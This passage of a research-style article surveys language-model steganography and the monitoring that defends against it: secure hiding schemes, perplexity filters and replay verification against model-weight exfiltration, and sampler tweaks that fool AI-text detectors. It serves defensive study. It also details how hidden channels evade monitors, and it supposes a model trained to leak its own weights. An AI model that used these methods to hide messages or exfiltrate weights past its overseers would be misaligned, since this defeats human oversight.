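Later work has mostly tried to use more of the available entropy and to do it faster. Yan and Murawaki treat the whole message as one large number. The range starts with every number of that length, and each token narrows it in proportion to the token's probability, so a token with a probability of 1/4 cuts the range to a quarter and conveys 2 bits. Their first version had a small rounding error. With a 16-bit message, a token with a probability of 0.65 should have received 42,598.4 of the 65,536 possible numbers but received 42,599, and the error grows as the range narrows. The final version removes this error with fresh random shifts that the sender and reader both know.

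On GPT-2, this scheme carried 5.93 bits per token, practically all of the entropy, at about 1,555 bits per second. In the same tests, SparSamp, another scheme from 2025, used 97% of the entropy at 1,268 bits per second, and the 2022 coupling scheme used 71% at 27 bits per second. Yan and Murawaki trained two classifiers to detect the messages, but their accuracy stayed near 50%. Three people who judged 250 texts with messages and 250 without did no better. Since the scheme has a proof, such tests mainly check that the software matches it.

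GPT-2 is old and small, however, and the researchers let it sample from its entire vocabulary. Newer chat models are much more certain of the next token. Pang and Bai (2025), in *Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling*, tested three models with about 7 billion parameters each on answering questions:

| Scheme | Model | Entropy (bits per token) | Hidden bits per token | Share of entropy used |
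|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schroeder de Witt and colleagues | GPT-2 | 5.83 | 4.16 | 71% |
| Yan and Murawaki | GPT-2 | 5.93 | 5.93 | 100% |
| Pang and Bai (2025) | Qwen2 | 2.06 | 1.88 | 91% |
| Pang and Bai (2025) | Mistral | 0.99 | 0.90 | 91% |
| Pang and Bai (2025) | Llama 3 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 93% |

A 128-bit message takes about 22 tokens of GPT-2's text but almost 200 of Llama 3's. Hiding the message hardly affected perplexity, which was 4.76 with messages and 4.78 without on Qwen2, and 2.08 and 1.99 on Mistral. It also added almost no time, with generation taking about 0.03 seconds per token with or without a message. The scheme needs only a model interface that accepts a seed, so the sender doesn't need to see any probabilities.

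The older coupling scheme did badly on these models. On Mistral, it took almost 4 seconds per token and the reader recovered only 88% of the bits correctly, whereas Schroeder de Witt and colleagues had reported less than one error in a million bits in their own tests.

Pang and Bai (2026), in *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding*, proved that a scheme's capacity can come as close to the entropy as its user wants. The recipient keeps a list of messages that are still possible, up to about a million, and each new token rules some of them out. A token with a probability of 1/4 leaves about a quarter of the list. Earlier schemes often decoded some bits immediately from each token and wasted any further information it carried.

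### What these schemes need

All of these schemes depend on a key that the sender and reader share and the monitor's operator doesn't have. The sender must also avoid reusing the same random numbers for several choices, because doing so can leave a pattern even when each token looks normal alone. The guarantee covers only the text, and doesn't protect the sender from a verifier who knows the sampler's seed.

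The sender must also reproduce the ordinary distribution exactly, including the sampler's settings. A server that normally runs at a temperature of 0.7 would give away a sender who encodes messages at a temperature of 1. Hopper, von Ahn and Langford prove in the 2009 journal version of *Provably Secure Steganography* that nobody can hide messages securely without being able to sample from the ordinary source. A language model meets this condition much better than a human correspondent, whose distribution nobody knows. But if ordinary traffic consists of human letters, a perfect imitation of the model is still an imperfect imitation of the traffic. Yan and Murawaki express this with the triangle inequality:

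$$\mathrm{TV}(\text{traffic},\text{stegotext}) \le \mathrm{TV}(\text{traffic},\text{model}) + \mathrm{TV}(\text{model},\text{stegotext})$$

A perfectly secure scheme makes the last term zero and leaves the middle one unchanged, so it doesn't make machine text look more human. If Binoculars catches 90% of a model's ordinary answers, it will also catch 90% of the answers that carry hidden messages. These schemes therefore don't make it harder for a school to tell whether a model wrote an essay.

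Someone also has to control which token appears. An intruder on the server has this control, but whether models can hide messages without such help is a separate question for experiments. The text must then reach the reader unchanged. During the Second World War, postal censors sometimes deleted harmless sentences at random to destroy any messages hidden in them. Hopper and colleagues designed a scheme that survives limited changes, but they concede that a warden who can replace each message with a fresh draw from the ordinary source will destroy everything hidden in it. An operator could do the same by regenerating every answer on a machine that the intruder doesn't control, without knowing whether any answer contained a message.

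### The entropy limit and the filter on a data center

By the formula for mutual information, even a perfect scheme can't hide a message larger than the entropy of the text. Pang and Bai use this upper bound in both of their papers, and *STEAD* (2026), which describes a scheme for a different type of language model, a diffusion model, measures the scheme's capacity against the same limit. When tokens come from the model's own probabilities, their average surprisal equals their entropy, apart from chance variation. Text that averages 2 bits of surprisal per token, a perplexity of 4, therefore carries at most about 2 hidden bits per token.

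Schroeder de Witt and colleagues write that 30 seconds of synthetic voicemail could carry 225 kilobytes, but they probably meant kilobits. At 24,000 sound samples per second and their measured entropy of 0.35 bits per sample, the limit is about 252 kilobits, or 32 kilobytes.

A similar limit applies to a sender who doesn't imitate the model perfectly. If a filter rejects any 1,000-token text that averages more than 2 bits per token, every text that passes has a probability of at least 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰ under the scoring model. The probabilities of all 1,000-token texts add up to 1, so at most 2²⁰⁰⁰ can pass. Choosing one of these conveys at most 2,000 bits, or 250 bytes, whatever code the sender uses and however poor the scoring model is. A real filter would need a looser threshold, because many ordinary texts score above the average.

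This limit was the main issue in a dispute about a proposal to guard model weights with a filter based on a small language model. Adam Karvonen's *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, which made the proposal, argued that it would be extremely hard to make terabytes of weights look like natural language. Ryan Greenblatt, whose earlier proposal to limit uploads had inspired the post, replied that it was quite easy. An attacker who controls the data center also controls the sampling, and can encode any bits in the entropy of natural language.

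Greenblatt suggested compressing the outgoing traffic. A good compressor built on the small model shrinks each text to roughly its total surprisal, so text with an average surprisal of 2 bits per token compresses to about 2 bits per token. The operator can then put a hard physical limit on the number of bits sent out without having to decide which texts look abnormal, because an improbable text uses up more of the allowance.

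He added that compression could go further if it were part of the sampling. The operator would then send only the information needed to get from the small model's predictions to the large model's output, which is the KL divergence between the two. If the large model's text has an entropy of 2 bits per token and the small model's average surprisal on it is 2.5, ordinary compression sends 2.5 bits per token and this method would send about 0.5, leaving the intruder correspondingly less room for a hidden message.

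Karvonen answered that his filter was meant mainly for an attacker with access to some of the machines, because he assumed the internet connection is easier to secure than everything inside the building. He added that the operator could run the filter first and compress afterwards. Even an attacker with a copy of the filter's model would have to send less information per token to keep the perplexity low. He wrote that colleagues who had hidden data in GPT-2's text had found a major trade-off between the two, but he had no figures.

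Greenblatt is right that the filter can't detect a well-hidden message, and that compression enforces the same kind of limit more securely. Karvonen is right that the filter still slows the thief down, and the newer schemes supply the figures he lacked. With perplexity essentially unchanged, Pang and Bai's 2025 scheme carried between 0.66 and 1.88 bits per token, compared with roughly 17 for tokens chosen without regard to plausibility. (An intruder whose imitation is imperfect has even less room, since under the square-root law the amount that is safe to hide grows only with the square root of the length of the text.)

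The thief may also be unable to decode the result. Most of the fast schemes require the reader to run the same model as the sender, and the thief doesn't have that model yet. Hopper and colleagues' construction avoids this problem because the reader needs only the key, but it carries at most one bit per piece of text. Even at the rates Pang and Bai measured, 2 terabytes of weights would take between 8.5 and 24 trillion tokens of ordinary-looking answers, compared with about 0.9 trillion tokens of gibberish if there were no filter.

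## The case that enough text exposes any imperfect disguise

Most disguises don't match the expected text exactly, and a difference too small to notice in one text can become obvious in a thousand. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) therefore argue in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that the impossibility theorem is too pessimistic, because it covers one text at a time. Their example is a Twitter account that may belong to a bot. A single post may reveal almost nothing about its author, but a detector can usually examine many posts from the same account.

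### A feature in 55% of machine texts

Suppose 55% of machine texts and 45% of human texts contain some feature, such as a numbered list, and the two sources don't otherwise differ. The total variation distance (TV) between them is then 0.1. A detector that flags every text with the feature errs 45% of the time, which is only slightly better than guessing at random.

Now suppose a monitor has 100 texts from the same source and labels them all machine-written if most contain the feature. It should find the feature in about 55 texts if the source is a machine and about 45 if it is a human, but chance typically moves the count by about 5 either way, so the monitor errs about 16% of the time. With 400 texts, the expected counts are 220 and 180, but chance typically moves the count by only about 10, so the error rate falls to about 2%. It falls because the gap between the expected counts grows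 in proportion to the number of texts, while chance variation grows only with the square root of that number.

No other rule would do better here. The best possible detector compares how probable the whole collection is under each source. For independent texts the probabilities multiply, so their logarithms add up:

$$\Lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2\frac{m(x_i)}{h(x_i)}$$

where m and h are the probabilities that the machine and the human would produce text x. A text with the feature adds log₂(0.55/0.45), or 0.29 bits, in favor of the machine, and a text without it subtracts the same amount. The total is positive exactly when most of the texts contain the feature. If a machine wrote them all, the evidence grows as follows:

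| Texts | Average evidence for the machine (bits) | Standard deviation (bits) | Error of the majority rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 45% |
| 100 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 16% |
| 400 | 11.6 | 5.8 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 29 | 9.1 | under 0.1% |

Small differences in average surprisal can add up in the same way. Suppose human texts average 3 bits per token, with a standard deviation of 0.5 across texts, and disguised machine texts average 2.95 with the same spread. That difference is too small for a monitor to classify a single text reliably, but a monitor that averages the scores of 1,600 texts from one source would misclassify the source only about 2% of the time.

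### How many texts are enough

Chakraborty and colleagues apply a standard result from information theory to the TV between whole collections of n independent texts:

$$\mathrm{TV}(m^{\otimes n},h^{\otimes n}) = 1 - e^{-nC + o(n)}$$

C is the Chernoff information, which is above zero whenever the two sources differ at all, and o(n) stands for terms that matter less as n grows. The distance therefore approaches 1 exponentially fast. In the 55/45 example, C is about 0.005, so in the long run the smallest possible error halves with about every 140 additional texts.

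Their main theorem puts the necessary number of texts in terms of the TV for a single text, written δ. To reach an AUROC of ε, it is enough to have

$$n \ge \frac{1}{\delta^2}\ln\frac{2}{1-\epsilon}$$

For an AUROC of 0.99, the number of texts is about 530 at a total variation distance of 0.1 and 53,000 at a distance of 0.01. Halving the distance quadruples the number of texts.

By the definition of TV, there is a set of texts that the machine is more likely to produce than the human, with the two probabilities differing by exactly δ. In the proof, the detector counts how many of the n texts fall in that set and places its threshold halfway between the counts expected from the machine and from the human. A standard inequality then limits the chance of error for either source to e^(−nδ²/2). The proof assumes that the best detector attains the highest AUROC the TV allows, although in general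 it is certain to meet that limit at only one threshold. Allowing for this at most doubles the number of texts needed.

Chakraborty and colleagues state the theorem in a notation that normally marks a minimum, but their proof shows that this many texts are enough. Sometimes far fewer will do, because rare giveaways are much more useful to a monitor than slight shifts in common habits. Suppose 10% of a machine's texts contain a phrase that no human ever uses, and the sources are otherwise alike. The TV is again 0.1, but the phrase has a 99% chance of appearing at least once in 44 machine texts, and it never causes a false alarm.

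The paper's experiments support the general trend better than they support the exact numbers. The AUROC of OpenAI's detectors and the commercial detector ZeroGPT rose from around 0.5 to 0.9 on news and Wikipedia passages as the amount of text increased. In another test, a simple classifier based on word counts reached 0.73 with one passage and 0.97 with two. That jump is suspiciously large, because if the scores follow bell curves, a second equally informative passage should raise an AUROC of 0.73 only to about 0.81. The researchers trained the classifier on 30% of the pairs they built, and if the same passages also appeared in the test pairs, that overlap may explain part of the jump.

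They also estimated the TV between human and GPT-2 text from the frequencies of single words, then of longer and longer word sequences. The highest AUROC these estimates would allow rose from 0.58 for single words to 0.97 for six-word sequences. But with only 500 passages from each source, most six-word sequences occur just once, so even two samples of human text would seem to have little in common.

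### The square-root law

Researchers who hide messages in images reached a similar conclusion from the sender's side. In 1996 the computer scientist Ross Anderson suggested that the more material a monitor sees, the better it can estimate the material's statistics, and the smaller the share a sender can safely alter. Ker (2010), in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, traces how this idea became the square-root law, which he first proved in a simple form in 2006. With an imperfect method, the length of the message a sender can hide at a constant risk of detection grows only as the square root of the amount of material it is hidden in.

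Filler (2011), in *Imperfect Stegosystems*, gives a short derivation. The cover, meaning the material in which the sender hides the message, is a string of n independent bits, each of which is 1 with probability p. The sender replaces a fraction β of them with message bits that are 1 with a different probability q. For small β, the KL divergence between the original and the altered string is approximately

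$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx n\beta^2\,\frac{(p-q)^2}{2p(1-p)}$$

The fraction β is squared because the divergence is zero at β = 0 and never negative, so its slope there is zero. To keep the risk constant, the sender must keep nβ² constant by reducing β in proportion to 1/√n. The number of replaced bits, nβ, then grows as √n.

Suppose "big" and "large" normally appear equally often, but a careless sender's message produces "big" 70% of the time. In 10,000 choices between the two words, chance typically moves the count of "big" by about 50. If the sender uses the message to pick 125 of those words, the expected count rises by only 25, and the best test still errs about 40% of the time. With a million choices, the sender can replace 1,250 words at the same risk, which is ten times as many in a hundred times as much text. If the sender kept the original rate and replaced 12,500, the test would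 err less than 1% of the time.

Filler proves both halves of the law. As n grows, a warden can detect the message with as little error as desired if β shrinks more slowly than 1/√n, and the sender can become as safe as desired if β shrinks faster. If the sender also conveys information by choosing which bits to change, the message can grow slightly faster, as √n times log n. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (Ker, Pevný and colleagues, 2008) tested the law on three real methods of hiding data. Filler reproduces a result for one of them, F5, which hides data in JPEG images. When the detector's error was held at 10% or 25%, the largest message grew as the size of the image to the power 0.53 or 0.54, close to the predicted 0.5.

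The theorems need several assumptions. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (Filler, Ker and Fridrich, 2009) extends the proof to covers in which each element depends on the one before it, provided the sender alters each element independently of the others. Text from a language model can depend on words thousands of tokens earlier, so the proof doesn't carry over directly. The sender and the reader also need a secret key that grows at least in proportion to the message. In *The square root law of steganography* (2017), Ker distinguishes two meanings of the law and considers it a robust guide when used as a rule of thumb.

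*Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) advises taking the law "with a pinch of salt", because under other models of steganography the hidden message can grow in direct proportion to the cover. Perfectly secure schemes have this property because they leave no divergence to accumulate. Ker asks how anyone could know that a real system is perfect. This objection is more serious for photographs than for a language model's output, because the model computes the probabilities. The law still applies to a sender who only approximates the model's distribution, for example by using a compressed copy of the model or the wrong temperature.

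The same arithmetic applies to someone who mixes undisguised machine texts with human ones. If a machine writes 10% of an account's posts, the TV between one of its posts and ordinary human writing is a tenth of the TV for a fully automated account. In the 55/45 example, it falls from 0.1 to 0.01, and the monitor needs about 40,000 posts instead of 400 to reach an error of 2%.

### What more text cannot fix

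Pooling texts does not help if the match is exact, because the total variation distance stays zero for any number of texts. It also does not help if the monitor's score does not reflect the difference. For example, perplexity does not change when a model replaces a word with an equally probable one.

Errors in the reference distribution also accumulate as the monitor collects more text. If human writers use the feature from the earlier example in 45% of texts on average, but one person uses it in 52%, the majority rule will wrongly identify that person as a machine about 90% of the time with 1,000 texts. More text gives stronger evidence that a writer differs from the average human, but the cause may be the writer's first language or subject. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge related evidence that detectors relying on low perplexity flag many essays by non-native English speakers.

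The texts must also provide separate evidence. If 1,000 texts are ten texts copied 100 times each, the majority rule errs about 38% of the time, as it would with ten. Weaker dependence is common, because one person's posts share a subject and a chatbot may receive the same request from many users.

Chakraborty and colleagues extend their theorem to dependent texts with a parameter ρ, which is 0 when texts are independent and 1 when the earlier texts in a group fully determine what to expect from the next. They conclude that detection remains possible at any TV above zero, but the inequality in their proof holds only if the dependence is weak. For a TV of 0.1 and a single group of texts, ρ has to stay below about 0.05. Above that level, the proof does not guarantee detection, even with unlimited text.

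### Who can pool texts

A monitor can add up evidence only across texts it can link to the same source. A platform can combine the evidence from a thousand messages that a bot operator posts from one account, but if the operator spreads them over a thousand accounts, the platform has only one message to judge each account by, unless something else, such as a shared internet address, links the accounts.

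Teachers often have only one essay to judge. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, points out that the 1/TV² result gives no useful guarantee for one text when TV is small, and that the teacher usually doesn't know how the student writes. The essay may contain fifty sentences, but they all share the same writer's habits, so they don't establish whether those habits are a person's or a chatbot's.

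Garland shows how this ignorance limits a detector. Suppose 10% of students write so much like a chatbot that the TV distance between their essays and its output is at most 0.05. A detector that catches 80% of machine-written essays must then flag at least 75% of those students' own essays, or at least 7.5% of all honest essays. If the university instead caps the false positive rate at 1% for every student, and the closest student's TV distance from the chatbot is 0.05, the detector can catch at most 6% of machine-written essays. These figures are illustrative because nobody has measured how many students write that much like a chatbot. The distances of 0.9 or more found for recent assistants compare their output with human writing as a whole, so the closest students' distances remain unknown.

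Garland proposes collecting more evidence about each student, through several pieces of writing, drafts or an oral examination. If the teacher had earlier work that the student certainly wrote, they could compare the essay with that student's habits rather than with an average. A single new essay may still provide too little evidence to decide a close case.

A developer that monitors its own model is in a much better position. It can use its records to identify which model produced each answer, and it can run the same prompts on a trusted copy for a suitable reference distribution. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* makes a similar point about chatbots in general, since anyone with access can prompt them as often as necessary. Checking after every answer raises the risk of a false alarm, but sequential tests with a guaranteed error rate solve that problem.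 Pooling documents can also work against a model trained to imitate people. In one experiment, detection became possible again as documents accumulated.

Even a developer may detect a disguise too late, however, because the evidence accumulates only as the model produces text. A monitor that needs 400 answers to recognize a small change can't prevent harm from the first answer. An intruder can smuggle out a short cryptographic key in a single answer, but someone stealing a model's weights has to send trillions of tokens, and each one gives the monitor another chance to detect any flaw in the disguise that it can measure.

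## The case for checking the sampling instead of the text

A perfectly hidden message leaves no trace in a text's statistics, so collecting more text doesn't help find it. But if the operator records the seed, a trusted machine can rerun the model with that seed and the same prompt, and check whether each token the server sent is the one the sampler should have drawn.

### How a seed fixes each token

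Suppose the model gives "big" a probability of 0.6, "large" 0.3 and "huge" 0.1. One common type of sampler lays the words end to end on a line from 0 to 1, so that "big" covers 0 to 0.6, "large" 0.6 to 0.9 and "huge" 0.9 to 1. It then derives a number between 0 and 1 from the seed and the word's position in the answer, and returns the word at that point on the line. If the number is 0.72, the word is "large".

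Other software, including the popular vLLM program, uses a method called the Gumbel-Max trick. From the seed it derives a separate random number g for every token in the vocabulary, and it picks the token with the highest total

$$z_i = \ell_i + T\,g_i$$

where ℓ is the token's logit and T the temperature. The random numbers follow a distribution that makes each token win, over many seeds, exactly as often as its probability requires. With a temperature of 1 and the logarithms of the three probabilities as logits, one seed might give these totals:

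| Word | Probability | Logit | Random number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "big" | 0.6 | −0.51 | 0.20 | −0.31 |
| "large" | 0.3 | −1.20 | 1.50 | 0.30 |
| "huge" | 0.1 | −2.30 | 0.40 | −1.90 |

With this seed, the sampler picks "large". A perplexity monitor would not flag "big", which is more probable, but a verifier who knows the seed accepts only "large".

Checking the sampling removes the freedom to choose between possible texts, which steganography needs. Perfectly secure schemes replace the sampler's random numbers with an encrypted message, and a verifier who knows what those numbers should have been can detect the substitution. The entropy limit leads to the same conclusion. Given the prompt and the seed, only one text is possible, so its entropy is zero and it can't carry a hidden message.

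An experiment by Karvonen and colleagues comes close to testing this, although they designed it to catch configuration errors. They had three models answer 2,000 prompts with the wrong seed. Such text resembles text with a perfectly hidden message, because every token is still sampled from the model's probabilities, but without using the random numbers the verifier checks against.

| Model | Average surprisal, right seed (nats) | Average surprisal, wrong seed (nats) | Matching tokens, right seed | Matching tokens, wrong seed |
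|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.51 | 99% | 76% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.38 | 0.38 | 99% | 79% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.27 | 0.27 | almost 100% | 85% |

The wrong seed hardly changed the average surprisal, but it produced a different token at 15% to 24% of positions. The rest matched mainly because the models gave those tokens such high probability that almost any seed would have selected them.

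### Why honest reruns disagree

Even with the right seed, a few tokens differ, because computers round their results and the order of additions affects the rounding. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits can get two different answers when it adds 1,000, 4 and 4. Adding from left to right gives 1,000, because 1,004 rounds down to 1,000 both times. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds up to 1,010. A language model adds a huge number of values for every token, in an order that depends on the type of chip, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different logits.

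Small rounding differences usually don't change the chosen word. If one moves the boundary between "big" and "large" from 0.6 to 0.6001, the word changes only if the sampler's random number falls between those two values. Mixture-of-experts models may vary more, because they send each token through only some of their sub-networks, and a small rounding difference can change which ones.

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that commercial services vary their answers even at a temperature of 0, when the sampler always takes the most probable token. Karvonen and colleagues cite its test of a large Qwen3 model, in which 1,000 runs of one prompt at that setting gave 80 different answers. Their own figure of over 98% matching tokens doesn't hold for every setup. For the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B, almost all tokens matched on identical equipment, but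 97% matched on a different type of chip and 95% with different software.

A single mismatch could also spoil the rest of the comparison. If the server wrote "big" and the verifier's rerun wrote "large", the two answers would diverge from that point on. The verifier therefore feeds the server's finished answer into the model and works out, at each position, which token should have followed the tokens the server sent. The model can process all the positions at once, which is typically 3 to 10 times as fast as writing the answer, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025).

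### Measuring how far a token missed

DiFR, the method of Karvonen and colleagues, scores each mismatch by its size. If t̂ is the token the verifier expected and t* the one the server sent, the score is the difference between their totals:

$$\delta = z_{\hat{t}} - z_{t^*}$$

A matching token scores 0. In the example above, sending "big" instead of "large" scores 0.30 − (−0.31) = 0.61, and sending "huge" scores 2.20. Rounding mostly changes which token has the highest total when two totals are nearly equal, so mismatches caused by rounding tend to have low scores. The verifier caps very high scores so that one odd token can't dominate, then averages the scores over many tokens and compares the result with honest runs.

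On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models, this average distinguished the wrong seed from honest operation with an AUROC of 0.98 after 30 tokens and over 0.999 after 100. The average needed 300 tokens to reach 0.999 when the server ran a version of the model with its weights compressed to 4 bits each.

Karvonen and colleagues also tested a provider that runs a compressed model and adjusts the sampler to restore the normal average surprisal. On Llama 3.1 8B, this reduced the accuracy of a surprisal check to near chance, while DiFR remained accurate. Only 93% of the tokens matched, compared with 99% for an honest provider.

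The surprisal check did better than DiFR at detecting a small temperature change when the verifier had to allow for several types of equipment. When the server ran Qwen3-30B-A3B at a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, DiFR's AUROC was only 0.77 after 10,000 tokens, and DiFR did no better than chance at false positive rates below 1%. The surprisal check caught the change because a higher temperature directly raises average surprisal. Karvonen and colleagues therefore recommend running several scores side by side.

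Comparing the model's internal calculations is more sensitive still, and can expose 4-bit compression from two tokens. But it shows only that the right model processed the text. A dishonest server could write any text, run the model over it afterwards and submit the resulting calculations, which would match.

### How much a thief could still send

Rinberg and colleagues use the same kind of replay to limit the theft of model weights. For each token in the vocabulary, they estimate the probability that an honest server with the recorded seed would have sent it, given the usual rounding noise. They call this the fixed-seed sampling likelihood, and a token is acceptable if its likelihood is above a threshold. If A_t is the set of acceptable tokens at position t, then whatever code a thief uses, an answer that passes can carry at most

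$$\sum_t \log_2 |A_t|$$

bits. A position with one acceptable token carries nothing, and a position with two carries at most one bit. Rinberg and colleagues suggest, as a simplification, that about 2% of positions have two acceptable tokens. A 500-token answer would then have ten such positions and could carry at most 10 bits.

Likelihood alone was too crude a test, because about 0.1% of honestly sampled tokens from the Qwen model received the worst possible score. A second test therefore checks the token's rank among the model's own predictions. In the main results, a token with a low likelihood counts as "suspicious" if it is among the model's top eight predictions and as "dangerous" if it isn't. A suspicious token can carry at most 3 bits, since it is one of eight.

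The experiments used 500 chat prompts, answers of up to 500 tokens and four models. On the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hidden information fell below 0.5% of the channel's capacity. At that rate, stealing a 1-terabyte model through a terabyte of daily traffic would take over 200 days instead of about one.

The paper's abstract gives a false positive rate below 10⁻², or 1%, for this result, but the body gives 10⁻²%, or 0.01%. The lower figure is probably intended, because the paper's graphs measure the rate in percent. The discrepancy matters because the rate is per token. If errors are independent, about 5% of honest 500-token answers would contain a token wrongly marked as dangerous at a rate of 0.01%, compared with more than 99% at a rate of 1%.

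Compared with a thief who already hides messages perfectly from a perplexity filter, the replay guarantees a slowdown of about five times, not 200. The factor of 200 assumes that the thief could otherwise use the full capacity of every token, about 16 bits, which would mean sending gibberish. The replay limits the thief to half a percent of that, or 0.08 bits. But a thief who has to get past the filter is already limited to roughly the entropy of normal text. For this model, that is about 0.39 bits per token, based on the average surprisal of 0.27 nats in Karvonen and colleagues' test. The real slowdown may be much greater, because the calculation assumes that the thief uses every acceptable token to the full.

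### What the verifier has to trust

Rinberg and colleagues assume that the intruder fully controls the server that writes the answers but not the machine that checks them. A tamper-proof log has to record every prompt, answer and seed. The guarantee covers only the text, so the intruder must have no other way to send data, such as varying the time between tokens.

The operator can replay a random sample of answers instead of all of them, provided the intruder can't predict which answers will be in the sample. If 1% of answers carry hidden data, a sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them.

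The intruder must also be unable to influence the seed. Otherwise it could encode information in the choice of seed, and every answer would still replay correctly. The paper's main description of the threat lets an outside accomplice choose seeds, but its appendix on trust rules this out. The formal security game draws the seed at random, so the proofs need the stricter assumption.

Replay also requires the model's weights, so only developers and people checking openly available models can use it. A teacher with a finished essay usually has neither the prompt nor the seed. Neither team tested its method on speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a server by using a smaller model to draft tokens for the main one.

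### Adding up evidence without adding up false alarms

A patient intruder may change so few tokens that the operator has to combine evidence across many answers, and checking after each one raises the risk of a false alarm. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues address this with an e-process, a running measure of evidence. The operator can check it after every answer, indefinitely, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays within a fixed limit.

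They first measured how often honest servers fail the replay:

| Model | Honest tokens that mismatch | Honest answers with at least one mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 41.2% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 87.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 79.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 74.8% |

An alarm for any mismatch would therefore be useless. But honest mismatches are concentrated at positions where the two highest totals are nearly equal. Where the totals were closest, roughly 10% to 40% of honest tokens mismatched, compared with fewer than 0.1% where the winner had the widest lead. The e-process therefore records whether an answer contains a mismatch where the winner led by at least a certain margin.

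Before monitoring begins, the operator collects answers from a server it trusts and calculates q, a cautious upper estimate of how often an honest answer contains such a mismatch. The evidence starts at 1. After answer number j, the monitor multiplies it by

$$E_j = 1 + \lambda_j\,(A_j - q)$$

where A_j is 1 if the answer contained such a mismatch and 0 if it didn't. The number λ_j works like the size of a bet that the mismatch will occur, and the monitor sets it using earlier answers only.

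Suppose q is 0.1 and λ stays at 5. An answer with such a mismatch multiplies the evidence by 5.5, and an answer without one halves it. If an honest server produces these mismatches 10% of the time, the average factor is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the evidence does not tend to grow. If tampering raises the rate to 50%, a typical pair of answers has one mismatch and multiplies the evidence by 5.5 × 0.5 = 2.75, so the total passes 200 after about 11 answers.

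The alarm sounds when the evidence reaches 200. By Ville's inequality, if the expected factor is never above 1, the chance of this happening is at most 1 in 200, however long the monitoring lasts. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues allow another 0.5% for the possibility that q is too low, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%. They run seven versions with different margins and average the evidence, so the operator doesn't have to guess which margin will expose an intruder.

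The researchers tested the method on 1,000 sequences of 250 answers for each model. When the tamperer didn't know the seed, every sequence set off the alarm, after a median of 6 answers for Llama-3.2-3B, 9 for Qwen3-32B, 10 for OLMoE and 14 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. No honest sequence set it off, but this is weaker evidence than 1,000 separate trials would be, because they built all the honest sequences for a model by drawing repeatedly from the same 250 answers. The 1% limit rests on the proof, which requires the prompts, model and equipment to stay as they were during calibration.

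For comparison, the researchers turned Rinberg and colleagues' classification into an alarm that sounded at the first dangerous token. It went off in at least 98% of the honest sequences and missed every sequence from the tamperer without the seed, whose tokens ranked too high to count as dangerous. Even a false positive rate of 0.01% per token would have produced many of these false alarms, because 250 honest answers contained between about 52,000 and 112,000 tokens, enough for 5 to 11 errors. (Rinberg and colleagues had left open how to combine results across tokens, so the failure is that of the simplest possible policy.)

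A tamperer who knew the seed was harder to catch, and some slower leaks went undetected within 250 answers. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that such leaks may be too slow to steal a whole model but could still reveal a small secret. Detection was weakest on the two mixture-of-experts models, because they often produced mismatches even without tampering, which made real tampering harder to distinguish.

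An exact replay would prevent a tamperer from hiding changes among mismatches caused by rounding. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that rounding is predictable and that a verifier can reproduce it exactly by simulating the original chip in software. The study examined two widely used programs for running models. According to its abstract, their results are repeatable without slower settings if the operator records the right information. The replay would still depend on a trustworthy log and seed.

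### Disguises that pass a replay

Replay can show that the server ran a particular model correctly, but it doesn't test whether that model's normal output is a disguise. If training has taught a model to write like a person, or to favor certain words as a signal, the disguise is in the weights. The trusted machine runs the same weights with the same seed and gets the same disguised text, so every token matches. Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge this limit in a footnote, noting that their scheme offers no defense if a model reveals its own weights as intended behavior.

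But a harmless difference can fail the test. Karvonen and colleagues checked five public services that offered Llama 3.1 8B. Two differed noticeably from the reference, probably in large part because they used an older format for presenting conversations to the model.

A disguise that a user requests in the prompt passes the check, as a learned one does, because the verifier replays the prompt along with everything else. If someone rewrites an answer after it leaves the server, the log still contains the original, which replays correctly. To detect any of these disguises, a monitor has to compare the text with something other than the same model's output, such as human writing or an earlier version's answers.

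## Do unusual sampling settings and rare words fool the detectors?

A monitor that lacks the seed and the model can only score the finished text, and anyone who runs an open model can change that score by adjusting the sampler. Dubois and colleagues report that small adjustments lowered a leading detector's AUROC from 0.99 to about 0.01. That figure greatly overstates how well the disguise works, although their data also show one real detector failure and a gradual loss of accuracy that is harder to repair.

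### One model, 37 settings

They started with 2,000 human-written English texts from *RAID* (2024), a public benchmark for detectors. For each text, they gave the matching prompt to Llama-3.2-3B, a small open base model, and generated 37 machine versions of up to 512 tokens. One version used the model's probabilities unchanged, and the other 36 came from trying six values for each of six sampler settings. These settings were temperature, a repetition penalty, which makes tokens that have already appeared less likely, and four ways of discarding unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling, for example, keeps only the k most probable tokens, while top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p.

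They tested Binoculars, Fast-DetectGPT and a classifier they trained from RoBERTa, an older language model. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT had close to ideal conditions, because they scored the texts with the same model that wrote them and its instruction-tuned version.

| Text | Mean perplexity | Binoculars AUROC | Fast-DetectGPT AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 14.3 | | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 2.6 | 0.993 | 0.947 |
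| Temperature 0.9 | 11.1 | 0.945 | 0.873 |
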